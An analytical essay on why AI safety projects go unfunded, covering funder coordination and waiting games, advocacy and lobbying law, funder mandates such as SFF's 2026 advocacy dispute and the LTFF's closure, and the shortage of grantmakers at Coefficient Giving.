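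When funders can watch each other, they must choose how long to wait before volunteering, as Weesie (1994) points out in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*. Charities know this waiting well, and Nonprofit AF's *Foundations, stop playing the reckless game of Funding-Chicken* complains about foundations that refuse to fund a project until someone else commits. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) lists "funder chicken" among the faults of AI safety grants, along with slowness and restrictions on how grantees may spend the money.

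However, funders may play chicken for two different reasons. One funder waits in the hope of saving money, while another waits because it is unsure about the project and would take someone else's commitment as a sign of quality. Sharing opinions about the project would help the unsure funder. But telling the thrifty funder that another funder is keen gives it more reason to wait, so the thrifty funder and the keen one need a rule for splitting the cost as well as more information.

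GiveWell needed such a rule in 2014, when a donor privately told it about a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a deworming charity. GiveWell thought SCI should receive at most $6.3 million, while the donor's own limit was $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the gift towards its target, it would have recommended $1 million less from other donors, and SCI would still have received $6.3 million. If the donor had said nothing until the end of the season, SCI would have received $7.3 million. GiveWell set its target at $6.8 million, halfway between these two totals, so that disclosing the gift would not cancel its whole effect on SCI's funding.

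GiveWell also chose not to post frequent updates on how much each charity had raised, because donors could have used them to wait each other out. It planned to announce only that a charity was sure to reach its maximum. A public, up-to-date record of which AI safety projects still need money would face the same problem. It would keep donors from funding a project twice, but it would also let them see whether someone else was about to pay.

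Something similar happened to an AI safety project, according to a grantee who asked to stay anonymous. The project was in talks with Open Philanthropy in late 2022 or early 2023 when it received $200,000 through SFF's early grants. Open Philanthropy then approved the lower of the project's proposed budgets, minus the $200,000. Open Philanthropy broke no promise, but if it would otherwise have paid that budget in full, SFF's grant gave the project no extra money and left Open Philanthropy with $200,000 more to spend elsewhere. Another researcher whose grant was reduced in the same way thought it extremely reasonable, since he had no use for more money.

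Oliver Habryka, who has evaluated grants for SFF and now runs Lightcone Commons, follows a rule much like GiveWell's when the other funder has a similar budget. Each funder pays half of what it would have given on its own. If one would have given a project $400,000 and the other $600,000, the project gets $500,000. Lightcone Commons' software also splits costs between funders, but each funder's share depends on how much it is giving away in total.

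### Why good organisations still have gaps

The waiting game only partly describes AI safety, because one funder is much larger than the rest. When a strong, well-known group is short of money, a smaller funder may reasonably assume that Coefficient will fund it, or that Coefficient has looked and found something wrong, but the smaller funder usually can't tell which.

In a reply to Scott Alexander in May 2026, Muehlhauser gave four general reasons why good groups still have funding gaps, and suggested that a big grant might have gone through without Alexander hearing of it. These reasons support different explanations, and another funder would respond differently to each if it knew which one applied.

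| Why the group has a gap | What is scarce | What another funder could do |
|---|---|---|
| It wants donors other than Coefficient, whose money is scarcer | Money from other donors | Give |
| It could do more good, but not enough to meet Coefficient's bar | Money, if a bigger budget would lower the bar | Give if its own bar is lower |
| It found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and Coefficient cannot keep rechecking | Grantmakers' time, which leaves Coefficient's information out of date | Ask what has changed, and perhaps give |
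| It is in Coefficient's queue for a renewal | Grantmakers' time | Cover the wait |
| Coefficient has just approved a large grant and the news has not spread | Information | Give elsewhere |

Only the unannounced grant is purely an information problem, and in that case the group isn't really short of money. Out-of-date knowledge is partly an information problem, but Coefficient's knowledge is out of date because its staff don't have time to update it. So the list supports the staffing view of why Coefficient leaves gaps more than the information view.

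The situation looks different to the other funders. A commenter called Larks replied that it would be very useful for Coefficient to tell SFF which of these reasons applied to each applicant. This may be the best practical case for sharing information, because Coefficient's staff often know the reason already and would have hardly any new work to do. A short label would save SFF's evaluators from guessing. If a group is waiting in a queue, SFF could give it enough money to get through the next six months. If Coefficient has turned a group down after a long investigation, SFF's evaluators would at least know to ask why.

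The labels would have drawbacks. A group might not want SFF to know that it fell below Coefficient's bar, and SFF's evaluators might give that fact more weight than it deserves, since Coefficient rejects many good proposals. SFF could also give a group less if it knew that a large renewal from Coefficient was coming. That would leave the group even more dependent on Coefficient, which some of these groups are trying to avoid.

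Muehlhauser's reply contains some direct evidence that the two funders know different things. Although he was a managing director at the largest funder, he was not familiar with many of the grantees in SFF's latest batch. He had specific information that made him pessimistic about some others, and he wondered whether people with more time and context would have made the same grants. If they had talked, SFF might have avoided some bad grants and he might have found some good ones.

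Even perfect information sharing would do little for the projects Coefficient most wants to fund, because many of them do not exist yet. Muehlhauser expected the staff hired in that round, at least on his team, to spend most of their time on planning and on finding founders for new projects.

### Advisers whom donors can trust

A new donor may have a good list of projects and still not know whose opinions of them to trust. Habryka called this trust bottleneck "very intense" in a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund.

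Someone who made a fortune from a company usually watched that money closely and could judge progress by sales or profits. Charitable projects rarely have such clear measures. A busy donor can hire an expert, but that means handing a large part of the fortune to a stranger whose results are hard to check. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the agent may pursue their own interests and the principal, who hired them, cannot easily tell. An adviser could take 5% of the money, or recommend grants that merely sound good, and the donor might never notice.

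Habryka thinks donors usually turn to people they already know. They set up a family office or, as he wrote in *Lightcone Commons*, ask relatives and old friends to manage their giving. Those people may be trustworthy but know nothing about AI safety. Other donors put off the decision and give nothing for years.

He sees GiveWell as the best example of a solution, because it published its reasoning in enough detail for donors to check. He thinks this helped persuade Moskovitz to trust the people who later ran Open Philanthropy. He complains that Coefficient now publishes few assessments that outsiders can check, and that Longview relies on close relationships with its donors and recommends only grants that look respectable. He also thinks people in effective altruism praise Longview more than they should, because they fear the donors' money would otherwise never reach charity.

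Habryka was about to launch a competing service that charges donors a fee, so he had a reason to criticize the existing ones. When Chen wondered why Anthropic employees seemed to be planning to give mostly through Longview, Habryka asked what alternative they had. He conceded that Longview's advisers would probably do better than others in the same position. Donors do seem willing to trust Coefficient, which by May 2026 was advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. But these donors rely on a few advisers who know each other, so an opinion the advisers share will affect most of the money.

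In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects new donors to do badly by default. He thinks they will give much of their money to safe, familiar choices or to cautious intermediaries that all make the same mistakes, and will miss small or odd projects. He adds that they have a reason to stay away from the field altogether, because someone known to be giving money away may find it hard to have normal friendships and honest conversations.

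If this is right, most of the knowledge donors lack is about evaluators. Habryka's estimates imply that having it would save them time. He suggests that a donor set aside about 50 hours per round to choose projects directly, even with every application on one platform. He estimates that deciding only which evaluators to follow takes about 10 hours, and that a donor who brings a trusted evaluator can finish in two or three.

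### Judging what everyone can see

Those 50 hours are also a problem for the information view. Even after the platform has found the projects and put the applications in one place, a donor needs more than a week of full-time work to choose between them. Some applications, such as one for research on deception in AI models, are still hard to judge after everyone has read them.

SFF's 2026 round is a good test of this view because its evaluators already shared what proponents want funders to share. They worked from one pool of more than 200 applications, with notes and AI tools to help. Mowshowitz was taking part for the fourth time and already knew many of the applicants. SFF expected evaluators to spend about 30 hours, or less than nine minutes per application. He spent more than that, sometimes several times more, and still felt "starved for time". He thought the process was clearly breaking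 down.

Sharing information can reduce the time that funders waste, but SFF's evaluators still ran out of time, partly because its way of sharing required every evaluator to deal with all the applications several times. Lightcone Commons responds by letting evaluators stick to subjects they know, though it also needs them to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started and another 20 to 30 each round.

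Mowshowitz also wrote that he would have been happy to see the projects he chose receive vastly more money than the round had available. If his judgement is sound, some projects were short of money even after an informed evaluator had found them, which counts against the claim that the field has enough money. But this is one evaluator's opinion, and Coefficient might have judged that many of the same projects fell below its funding bar.

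The founders of grantmaking.ai hope that AI will save much of the expert time. In April 2026, they expected AI agents to be gathering and cleaning up information about projects, and helping to evaluate it, within a year or two. An agent could warn funders when an organisation was running out of money, or pick out projects that matched a donor's interests. These jobs mostly involve finding and organising facts, but a funder would still have to decide whether to trust the agent's view of a project, as it does now with an adviser's.

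When funders share opinions, they also risk copying each other's mistakes. Suppose, in the example of the 100 good projects, that a funder who investigates a project wrongly rejects it half the time. Three funders who each investigate 40 projects independently will fund any given project with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, so about 49 of the 100 get money. If they instead divide a common list and accept each other's verdicts, they investigate every project once and fund 50. They save 20 investigations but lose almost all the benefit of finding the missing projects, because no rejected project gets a second chance.

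They would do better to use the 20 investigations they saved on fresh looks at rejected projects. If the second funder is also right half the time, and its errors are independent of the first funder's, that adds 10 projects, for a total of 60. But a funder who has read the first rejection may repeat it. Some of the work that looks wasteful in the earlier table is therefore useful, because it protects good projects from one funder's bad judgement.

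For harmful projects the effect is the opposite. If a harmful project applies to three funders who never talk, and each has a 10% chance of missing the harm, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A warning from the first funder to notice the harm could prevent most of those grants. Funders therefore have a strong reason to share specific evidence of harm, and a weaker one to share a general impression that a project is not very good.

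grantmaking.ai had to make this choice in its first round. As Brooks (2026), in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, describes it, applications were mostly public, three reviewers assessed them, and the site set aside $100,000 for its best commenters to give away. One reader worried that reviewers would be swayed by early comments and famous names, and suggested collecting their first opinions privately and then recording how they changed after discussion. Brooks agreed. The team had considered hiding the reviewers' scores from each other but had decided not to do it in that round.

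## Projects that fall outside every funder's mandate

Giving existing funders more money or better information won't help a project that all their mandates rule out. But some mandates are much easier to get around than others, depending on whether they come from the law, donors' wishes, worries about reputation or the way funders divide work between teams.

### Who may pay for lobbying

The law matters most for political work. A US 501(c)(3) charity may lobby only within limits and may not take part in election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby without limit if its main purpose is social welfare, but donations to it are not tax-deductible.

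Private foundations such as Good Ventures face tighter rules. They cannot pay for political campaigns, and they owe tax on money they spend on lobbying. They may fund a 501(c)(4)'s other, non-partisan work, but then they must check and report how the group spends the grant, and most would rather not. Most donor-advised funds (charitable accounts from which people recommend grants after taking their tax deduction) can't give to 501(c)(4)s. So lobbying depends mainly on individuals giving money they have not already put into a foundation or a donor-advised fund.

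Advocacy is short of money while research is not, according to a 2026 post, *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*. Coefficient Giving gave $36.6 million to the research group Redwood Research and nearly $40 million to MATS. The CAIS Action Fund, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025. Eleven big technology companies spent more than $105 million lobbying the federal government that year, though presumably on taxes and trade as well as AI.

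The post also works out what a deduction is worth. Suppose someone with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3). Under the rules that began in 2026, the first 0.5% of income given away, here $25,000, earns no deduction. The other $975,000 saves federal tax at 35%:

$1,000,000 − 0.35 × $975,000 = $658,750.

The donor could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) at the same personal cost, so the 501(c)(4) has to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. The difference can disappear for smaller gifts. For example, someone with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000 gets no federal deduction either way. The calculation also changes if the donor gives shares, as many employees of AI companies would.

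The lobbying figures show how large the opposition is, but not how many good advocacy projects lack money. The author first searched for the word "policy" and counted only three policy grants among 158 that Coefficient had made in 2025. A commenter pointed out at least five more of over $1 million each. The author admitted that the search was unreliable, but replied that all of those grants seemed to have gone to 501(c)(3)s.

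Another commenter doubted that tax status was the main problem, because advocacy groups that are 501(c)(3)s, such as Palisade and PauseAI, were also short of money even though any foundation could legally support them. This commenter, who had already called advocacy much more neglected than technical research in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), thought most big funders didn't like advocacy. In 2024 Coefficient gave $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a bipartisan 501(c)(4), which suggests that the law is only part of the explanation.

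Evidence from individual groups is mixed. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* attributes the closure of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, to both hiring mistakes and funders who set an unreasonably high bar for advocacy. A lobbyist with five or six years of experience, who wanted to move into AI safety in the UK, had seen only one or two suitable jobs in the past 6 to 12 months, so at least some people are waiting for organisations that could hire them. But the campaign group ControlAI was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more, which an organisation desperate for money probably wouldn't do. In a comment on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, an adviser to donors still recommended giving to AIPN, which lobbies Congress, but believed it already had funding for most of 2026.

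The same adviser, Zach Stein-Perlman, thought some gifts to politicians and political action committees (PACs, which raise money for elections) were about five times as impactful as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. If he is right, the largest gap is in the work foundations are least able to fund. One rich donor can't easily fill it either, because the law limits how much each person may give to a candidate, and Anthropic's employee PAC accepts at most $5,000 per person per year.

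Super PACs can take much larger sums, and some of that money now passes through 501(c)(4)s, which don't have to name their donors. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety laws, has passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs this way. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* objects to the secrecy. But anonymity also lets people give to a campaign without being publicly linked to it.

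### What Good Ventures chose not to fund

A donor may also legally refuse to fund something for any reason. Because Good Ventures supplies so much of the field's money, its choices leave large gaps. Around the end of 2024, Todd listed four kinds of work that it had stopped funding and several others that it funded only partly or not at all. Some of these gaps have since narrowed, judging mainly by the grants and plans that Manifund and Coefficient have described.

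| Kind of work | Todd's account | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Republican-leaning think tanks | Stopped | Coefficient still gave some conservative groups as an example of a poor fit for Good Ventures in October 2025 |
| The rationality community, a movement around the forum LessWrong | Stopped | Moskovitz helps fund Lightcone Commons, run by the organisation behind LessWrong |
| Digital sentience (whether AI systems can have experiences) and other "post-alignment" causes | Stopped | Macroscopic funds work on AI welfare, and the Transformative AI Fund will consider a few grants |
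| High school outreach | Stopped | No clear change |
| Think tanks outside the US | Not fully funded, since many don't want to seem influenced by Americans | Astralis, a British and Swedish foundation, funds work in Europe and Asia |
| Technical safety nonprofits | Probably underfunded, partly because Coefficient struggled to hire | Coefficient has greatly expanded its grants |
| Nuclear security | Not an official cause | Longview has a fund for it, but the Transformative AI Fund covers it only where it involves AI |

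The biggest change was in technical safety, where Good Ventures had been willing to pay all along and Coefficient needed more staff. More money from Good Ventures could not have met the needs of think tanks outside the US, for which it matters who the funder is. They gained a suitable funder in Astralis, which takes money from more than a dozen donors in several countries and none from major AI companies. Astralis has supported the Simon Institute, a group working on AI at the UN that Todd had suggested to donors.

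The change for the rationality community is harder to judge. Moskovitz's money may now reach projects that his own foundation would not have supported, if other people recommend them. But his contribution to a shared platform doesn't mean that Good Ventures has resumed its grants to Lightcone or similar groups, and Lightcone Commons had not published its first grants by 1 November.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's dispute over advocacy

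In 2026 Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs SFF, tried to keep some advocacy projects from being funded. This came from the fund's administrators rather than its donors. Oliver Habryka told Chen that SFF had suddenly blocked all Speculation Grants to advocacy organisations. About 25 groups had been told to expect money through the usual process. He guessed that the block delayed between $3 million and $10 million, including one grant of $500,000.

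These groups had relied on the grants for quick money and a guaranteed place in the main round. SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, said that over $8 million of these grants were approved in April and May. If Habryka's guess is roughly right, the delayed grants totaled about as much as those approved in these two months.

Habryka also objected to a rule against advocating violence. He said SFF would permanently ban anyone who did anything that even remotely looked like this, including telling a joke in which a fictional character advocated violence. He thought such rules discouraged legitimate speech and encouraged people to use them against political opponents. He said the blocked grants had pushed him to launch Lightcone Commons.

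SFC explains its position in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). It takes responsibility for the effects of grants it helps to arrange, and it may refuse to help when it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. It doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would predictably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. It asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants.

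SFC first gave evaluators the impression that this panel could approve or veto grants. It now says the panel has no power to decide, and Ashkie took responsibility for the miscommunication. On 9 September he acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, whose recommendations SFC had sometimes declined to carry out.

One of those evaluators wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the new eligibility policies seemed confusing, wasted evaluation time and could make SFF miss good grants. The panel may have added another problem, because its four named members include the Center for AI Safety, which has its own political arm and could compete with some applicants for money. SFC tells evaluators how many opinions were positive and negative, but only its staff and funders see who gave them. This secrecy makes it easier for panel members to be frank,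 but it also means a rejected applicant can't tell whether a rival objected.

SFC and Habryka disagree about how much responsibility an administrator has for the speech and campaigns it helps fund. SFC sees itself as a participant with its own judgement, while Habryka wants a platform that mostly carries out what evaluators and donors decide. Settling this didn't require finding more money or discovering the applicants, because the donors had funds and some evaluators already supported the projects.

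### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

For years, the LTFF was the main place where someone with a small, unusual project could apply at any time without an introduction. It made between 100 and 200 grants a year up to 2024, but only 20 in 2025, the year before it closed.

*Closing the LTFF* gives several reasons for the fund's closure. The managers had other work that felt more impactful, and its author, who ran the fund, did not think full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop deep views about the field. He had also begun to avoid some grants to individuals, companies and policy work, including some of those he was most excited about, because they caused trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which housed the fund.

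He called this "a reasonable trade for CEA to make", though he no longer wanted to make it himself. CEA's limits seem to have narrowed what the LTFF supported before it closed. But most of what the fund supported caused no such trouble, so it would be too strong to say that the limits closed it.

The managers closed the fund instead of handing it to a new team because they decided that donors had trusted them personally. They kept control of about three-quarters of the remaining money and are giving most of that through Lightcone Commons, which accepts individuals, companies, 501(c)(4)s and groups outside the US. The other quarter or so goes to the Transformative AI Fund, which also accepts the kinds of projects that had caused trouble, and CEA is working on handling such projects better. By 1 November the new fund had published no grants, so it was too early to know whether it could make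 them more easily.

Donors lost recommended funds too. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds, decided that it could not rely on its earlier evaluation of the LTFF to recommend the new team. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says it also had to remove Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which was closing as well.

### Problems that belong to no team

A project can go unfunded without any funder deciding against it, because each one reasonably thinks it belongs to someone else. Suppose a group wants to help hospitals prepare for cyberattacks by AI systems. An AI safety funder may see this as ordinary cybersecurity, a health funder may see it as a technology problem, and a cybersecurity funder may leave hospitals to the government.

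Evan Miyazono founded Atlas Computing partly to find work like this. Atlas began with formal methods, which use mathematical proofs to show that software does what it should. It has since moved to what he calls "field strategy", which means identifying important problems, working out what could fix them and finding the people best placed to do it. In the Into AI Safety podcast episode *Mapping Civilization's Resilience Gaps w/ Dr. Evan Miyazono*, he discusses Atlas's map of gaps in society's resilience to AI and how to choose work when no organisation is obviously responsible for it.

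Such gaps are hard to count because a project that no team considers is never rejected. Smaller signs of the same problem appear inside funders. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, nobody at SFF is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. An organisation may have to explain itself from the beginning every time it applies.

Funders can fix this without raising any money by making someone responsible for projects that fall outside every mandate. Coefficient's teams are mostly organised by theme, but one of them also takes general applications. In September 2026, Coefficient stopped running its own grants for people changing careers. It gave the programme to BlueDot, along with money to support it, and now sends applicants there. The two organisations agreed on this before Coefficient stopped, so those applicants still have somewhere to apply.

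### Is it a shortage of money or of coordination?

Suppose the field's only donor has $10 million that may go only to research. Good research projects need $8 million and good advocacy projects need $3 million. The donor funds all the research and has $2 million left. That would cover most of the advocacy, but advocacy gets nothing because the money can't be spent on it.

A million dollars without restrictions would fund a million dollars of advocacy, while another million for research would fund none, and better descriptions of the advocacy projects wouldn't help. The projects therefore go unfunded for lack of money that can be spent on advocacy. It makes little sense to call this a coordination problem, because there is only one donor.

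A second donor can change the answer. Suppose this donor spends $3 million in unrestricted money on research, without knowing that the first donor would have paid for the same projects.

| Donors | Research funded | Advocacy funded | What would help advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m for research only | $8m | $0 | Unrestricted money |
| The same, plus $3m unrestricted that goes to research | $8m | $0 | Asking the second donor to switch |
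| The same, after the second donor switches | $8m | $3m | Nothing more needed |
| $10m for research only, plus $1m unrestricted that goes to advocacy | $8m | $1m | Another $2m of unrestricted money |

When donors restricted to research can cover all of it, flexible donors can give all their money to advocacy. Other funders can refer advocacy projects to the flexible donors until that money runs out. After that, only new money from a donor who is allowed to fund advocacy will help.

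Some of the field's gaps look like the second row. *SFF is very suboptimal* reports that Good Ventures is often happy for flexible funders to support good projects that it can't or won't fund, rather than groups it fully funds. But its author thought that SFF's evaluators paid too little attention to what Good Ventures would fund anyway, partly because their software did not make this obvious. SFF does help with referral, though. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists what its evaluators would have funded with more money, so that other donors could step in.

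Limits based on reputation can be easier to get around, because the same donors can sometimes give through a different intermediary. Tallinn and Moskovitz both fund SFF and Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons, so a group that SFC declines may still get their money through Lightcone Commons.

Legal limits can be much harder to undo. Once a donor has put shares into a private foundation or a donor-advised fund, that money can't pay for a campaign, however well funders coordinate later. For people about to become rich from AI company shares, where they put the money may matter more for advocacy than any recommendation they receive afterwards.

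### What "2 to 5 times as cost-effective" means

The October 2025 estimate by Coefficient Giving, that outside donors could fund work 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants, gives some idea of how much these restrictions cost. The range could partly reflect matching by groups that limit Good Ventures to half their budget. Suppose Good Ventures' marginal grants do 1 unit of good per dollar and such a group does *r* units. An outside donor's dollar then does *r* units directly and lets the group accept a second dollar, from Good Ventures, that also does *r*. But Good Ventures would otherwise have spent that second dollar on something worth 1, so the total gain is:

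*r* + *r* − 1 = 2*r* − 1.

The gain is 2 if *r* is 1.5 and 5 if *r* is 3, so a range of 2 to 5 could come from projects only 1.5 to 3 times as good as Good Ventures' marginal grants. Todd gave the same range for the higher bar in the SFF round, but that is probably a coincidence. The formula applies only to groups that Good Ventures is willing to fund, and there is no sign that Coefficient calculated its range this way.

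The estimate also compares opportunities that Coefficient picked for donors with the last grants Good Ventures would make. Good Ventures' best grants are probably several times better than its last ones too, so the range doesn't show that the work Good Ventures leaves out is better on average than the work it funds.

Even so, a gap this large would be strange if money could move freely, because Good Ventures could move money from its weakest grants to the better projects until the two were about equally good. If the estimate is right, Good Ventures' mandate and grantees' wish for independence prevent this, and a dollar from another donor is worth considerably more than a dollar from Good Ventures.

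The advantage should shrink as other donors fund the best of these opportunities. These donors gave over $200 million across all causes through Coefficient Giving in 2025, more than double the previous year's total, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). An estimate from October 2025 may therefore be too high for someone who starts giving in 2027, unless Good Ventures' marginal grants have become less valuable as it spends more.

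### Why funders keep their mandates

Funders have good reasons to limit what they support. The LTFF's managers were spending money that donors had given for a stated purpose. A fund that paid for whatever its managers liked best could do more good for a while, but donors would have less reason to trust the next fund.

Some grants would also do harm. A campaign that makes AI safety look extreme could hurt groups that never received any of the money. Even a good project can suffer because of who funds it. According to the post on advocacy, Sam Bankman-Fried's support almost certainly hurt the congressional candidate Carrick Flynn. A conservative think tank might lose influence by taking money from Good Ventures, in which case both may be better off if Good Ventures refuses to fund it.

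When Coefficient invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. It does this to protect its policy work, even though it could have used any profits for AI safety. If it kept the shares, it would be funding policies that affect the value of its own investments.

Narrow mandates also save time. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz said he planned to leave out most applications outside the areas he knew. This works well if another evaluator covers those applications.

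It also matters whether funders have the same reason for not funding a project. If five funders have each reviewed a campaign and concluded that it would backfire, leaving it unfunded may protect the field, and a sixth funder should be careful about supporting it. If one can't fund it because it is a foundation, another because it works only in Europe, and the rest because they fund only research, none of them has judged the campaign itself. An applicant who learns which limit applies before the round begins can look for a donor without that limit. The advocacy groups in SFF's 2026 round learned of the limit only after they had been told to expect the money.

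## The case that grantmakers and founders are the limit

A funder may have the money, know about a project and be free to support it, and still turn it down because nobody on the staff has time to investigate. Or nobody may have started a project for the funder to investigate. Julian Hazell and Luke Muehlhauser both argued in 2026 that the field has too few grantmakers. Others agree with them that money is plentiful but think founders are scarcer than grantmakers.

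### What the grantmakers report

Hazell spent two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team before leaving for Astralis. In March 2026 he estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide work full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 if programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs are included. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Manifund's table of thirteen funders lists 140 staff in total, but it is from eight months later and not all of them investigate grants. If 60 grantmakers handled everything the thirteen funders expect to give in 2026, each would be responsible for about $31 million.

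Grantmakers don't spend all their time on grants, either. Hazell guessed that he spent a third of his time on other work, such as advising grantees, hiring, and writing strategy memos. He regularly saw Coefficient reject proposals that were plausibly above its bar, or leave them waiting too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Without an investigation, nobody could know how many of those proposals were good.

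Muehlhauser, who oversees the same team, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that it had closed a request for proposals (a public invitation to apply for grants on a stated topic) to free staff for work that seemed more valuable, though he would have liked to do both. He also wrote that Coefficient Giving routinely hires fewer people in a round than it planned to. That spring, Coefficient was trying to fill more than ten posts on five teams, and told applicants that its biggest bottleneck was "people, not funding".

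80,000 Hours heard the same from other major funders. But Coefficient is its main funder, and the guide's author used to work there. Most of the other testimony comes from recruitment appeals, written by people who had an obvious reason to stress how much they needed staff, but who are also the only ones who have seen the queue of grant applications.

### Why creating a project takes more time

Grantmakers distinguish passive grantmaking, which means assessing the proposals they receive, from active grantmaking, which means designing a project and recruiting someone to run it. An applicant has already chosen a problem, made a plan and found at least one person willing to carry it out. In active grantmaking, the funder's staff have to do all of this. They study an area until they can tell what is missing, outline an organisation that would supply it, look for possible founders, try to persuade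 one to leave a job, and help the new organisation get started.

Many attempts to recruit applicants fail. Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, describes a grantmaker who persuades someone to apply, finds during the evaluation that they aren't suitable, and then has to reject them.

Some invented numbers illustrate how this affects the hours a funder spends per grant. Suppose investigating an application takes 40 hours and one in four leads to a $500,000 grant. The funder spends 160 hours per grant, or one hour for every $3,125. Now suppose an active project, for a grant of the same size, takes 100 hours of study and design, 60 hours of approaching possible founders and 40 hours of checking the best one, and half of these attempts end without a founder. The funder then spends 400 hours per grant, or one hour for every $1,250.

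With these numbers, an active grant has to do 2.5 times as much good as a passive one to justify the time. That is possible because a new organisation can grow, and later grants to it take less work. Coefficient's first grant to the programme that became MATS was $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project run by students, though Coefficient did not invent it. Muehlhauser's team moved towards active work because its staff expected powerful AI sooner and had received no good applications for many of the things they thought most necessary, including a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors.

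### From $40 million to $140 million

The most informative case is Coefficient's technical AI safety team. In *three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Mendel (2025) reported that the team had tripled its headcount in a year and expected its grants to grow from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a later MATS description of a fellowship with the team, puts the 2025 total at more than $150 million. Mendel added that the team thought the distribution of impact per dollar had stayed about the same.

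That last claim matters most, because a funder can always spend more by accepting weaker projects. If the extra $100 million did as much good per dollar as the first $40 million, there must have been good projects that nobody had had time to find or develop, so money doesn't seem to have been the limit. Coefficient's own review of 2024 described its spending on technical safety as too slow, partly because it had trouble hiring senior staff.

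But the team was judging its own work. Jake Mendel, who had joined it from Apollo Research in November 2024, was part of the growth he described and was writing to recruit more colleagues. He didn't explain how the team compared the two years. Few research projects funded in 2025 could have produced much by November, so the team was probably comparing how good the grants looked when it made them. At least one later post quoted the claim without the words "we think".

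The team also had only three grant investigators in November 2025, so "tripled" may mean it grew from one to three.

Several other things changed that year as staff grew. Coefficient Giving had decided that technical safety work was more valuable than it had thought. A new head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking started in about March, and by the end of the year the organization had an almost entirely new leadership team and had increased its total giving by more than half. The technical team might therefore have given away more than $40 million in 2025 even without new staff, though it's hard to see how one or two people could have handled $140 million without making much larger grants.

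One of Mendel's colleagues explained how spending could triple without quality falling. The colleague wrote that without Mendel, the team would have made fewer and worse grants in theory and in interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), because nobody else there knew those areas as well. If each new grantmaker covers a field the others were neglecting, the team can grow for some time before it has to accept weaker projects.

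As well as hiring, Coefficient Giving found ways to spend more in 2026 by shortening its investigations, requiring fewer approvals and making larger grants. That year it made most of the AI safety and biosecurity grants over $20 million in its history. These changes let each grantmaker do "much more", which suggests that grantmakers were short of time partly because of how Coefficient had chosen to use it.

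### The ratio objection

Marcus Abramovitch, replying to Muehlhauser, doubted that the field needed many more grantmakers. He extrapolated an older estimate to get about 1,400 people working full time on AI safety, assumed 50 grantmakers, and divided:

1,400 ÷ 50 = 28 people per grantmaker.

If a typical organisation has ten people, that is about three organisations per grantmaker. He argued that the real load should be lighter because many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants, and because renewing a grant to a well-known group shouldn't take long.

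A Coefficient grantmaker answered that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio was the wrong one to use, because grantmakers also deal with people who could work on AI safety if they had funding, and much of the job is drawing them in. Even renewing a grant can involve weeks of helping the group plan and hire. Abramovitch was unconvinced, writing that if there were one grantmaker for every worker, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do something else. He added that grantmakers who have more money than they can place might do more good by leaving to run projects themselves.

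His last point is a good one, but the ratio is a poor measure of workload because it leaves out rejected applicants. Investigating three organisations at 40 hours each would take a grantmaker 120 hours a year. If only one applicant in ten succeeds, making those three grants requires 30 investigations and 1,200 hours, which is most of a working year after other duties. Another commenter thought 28 was low compared with fields such as space technology, where applications can run to 75 pages, and asked why AI safety funders didn't make more use of part-time outside reviewers, as many other funders do.

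### 1,500 applications for ten posts

In June 2026 an unsuccessful candidate posted their rejection email from Coefficient. Coefficient had received over 1,500 applications for about ten jobs. A month earlier, Muehlhauser had written that it was extending the deadline because it had too few applications. Several readers concluded that there was no shortage of grantmakers, or that Coefficient cared too much about being hard to get into.

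Muehlhauser had already given part of the answer. Coefficient leaves posts empty rather than hire people below a certain standard, partly because they would take up the time of managers, who are also scarce. Another reader suggested hiring more managers. Hazell thinks that experienced people who can manage others are the hardest to find. A new grantmaker gets influence over a lot of money, and a busy manager can check a research paper more easily than a judgement about whether to back someone. He also thought Coefficient had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

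Mendel wanted people for the technical team who could succeed as researchers, but most of them would rather stay in research. When Coefficient offered him the job, it told him there was nobody else left to ask. He thought that seriously lowering the standard would do diffuse, long-term harm, but he acknowledged that the team might be wrong about this.

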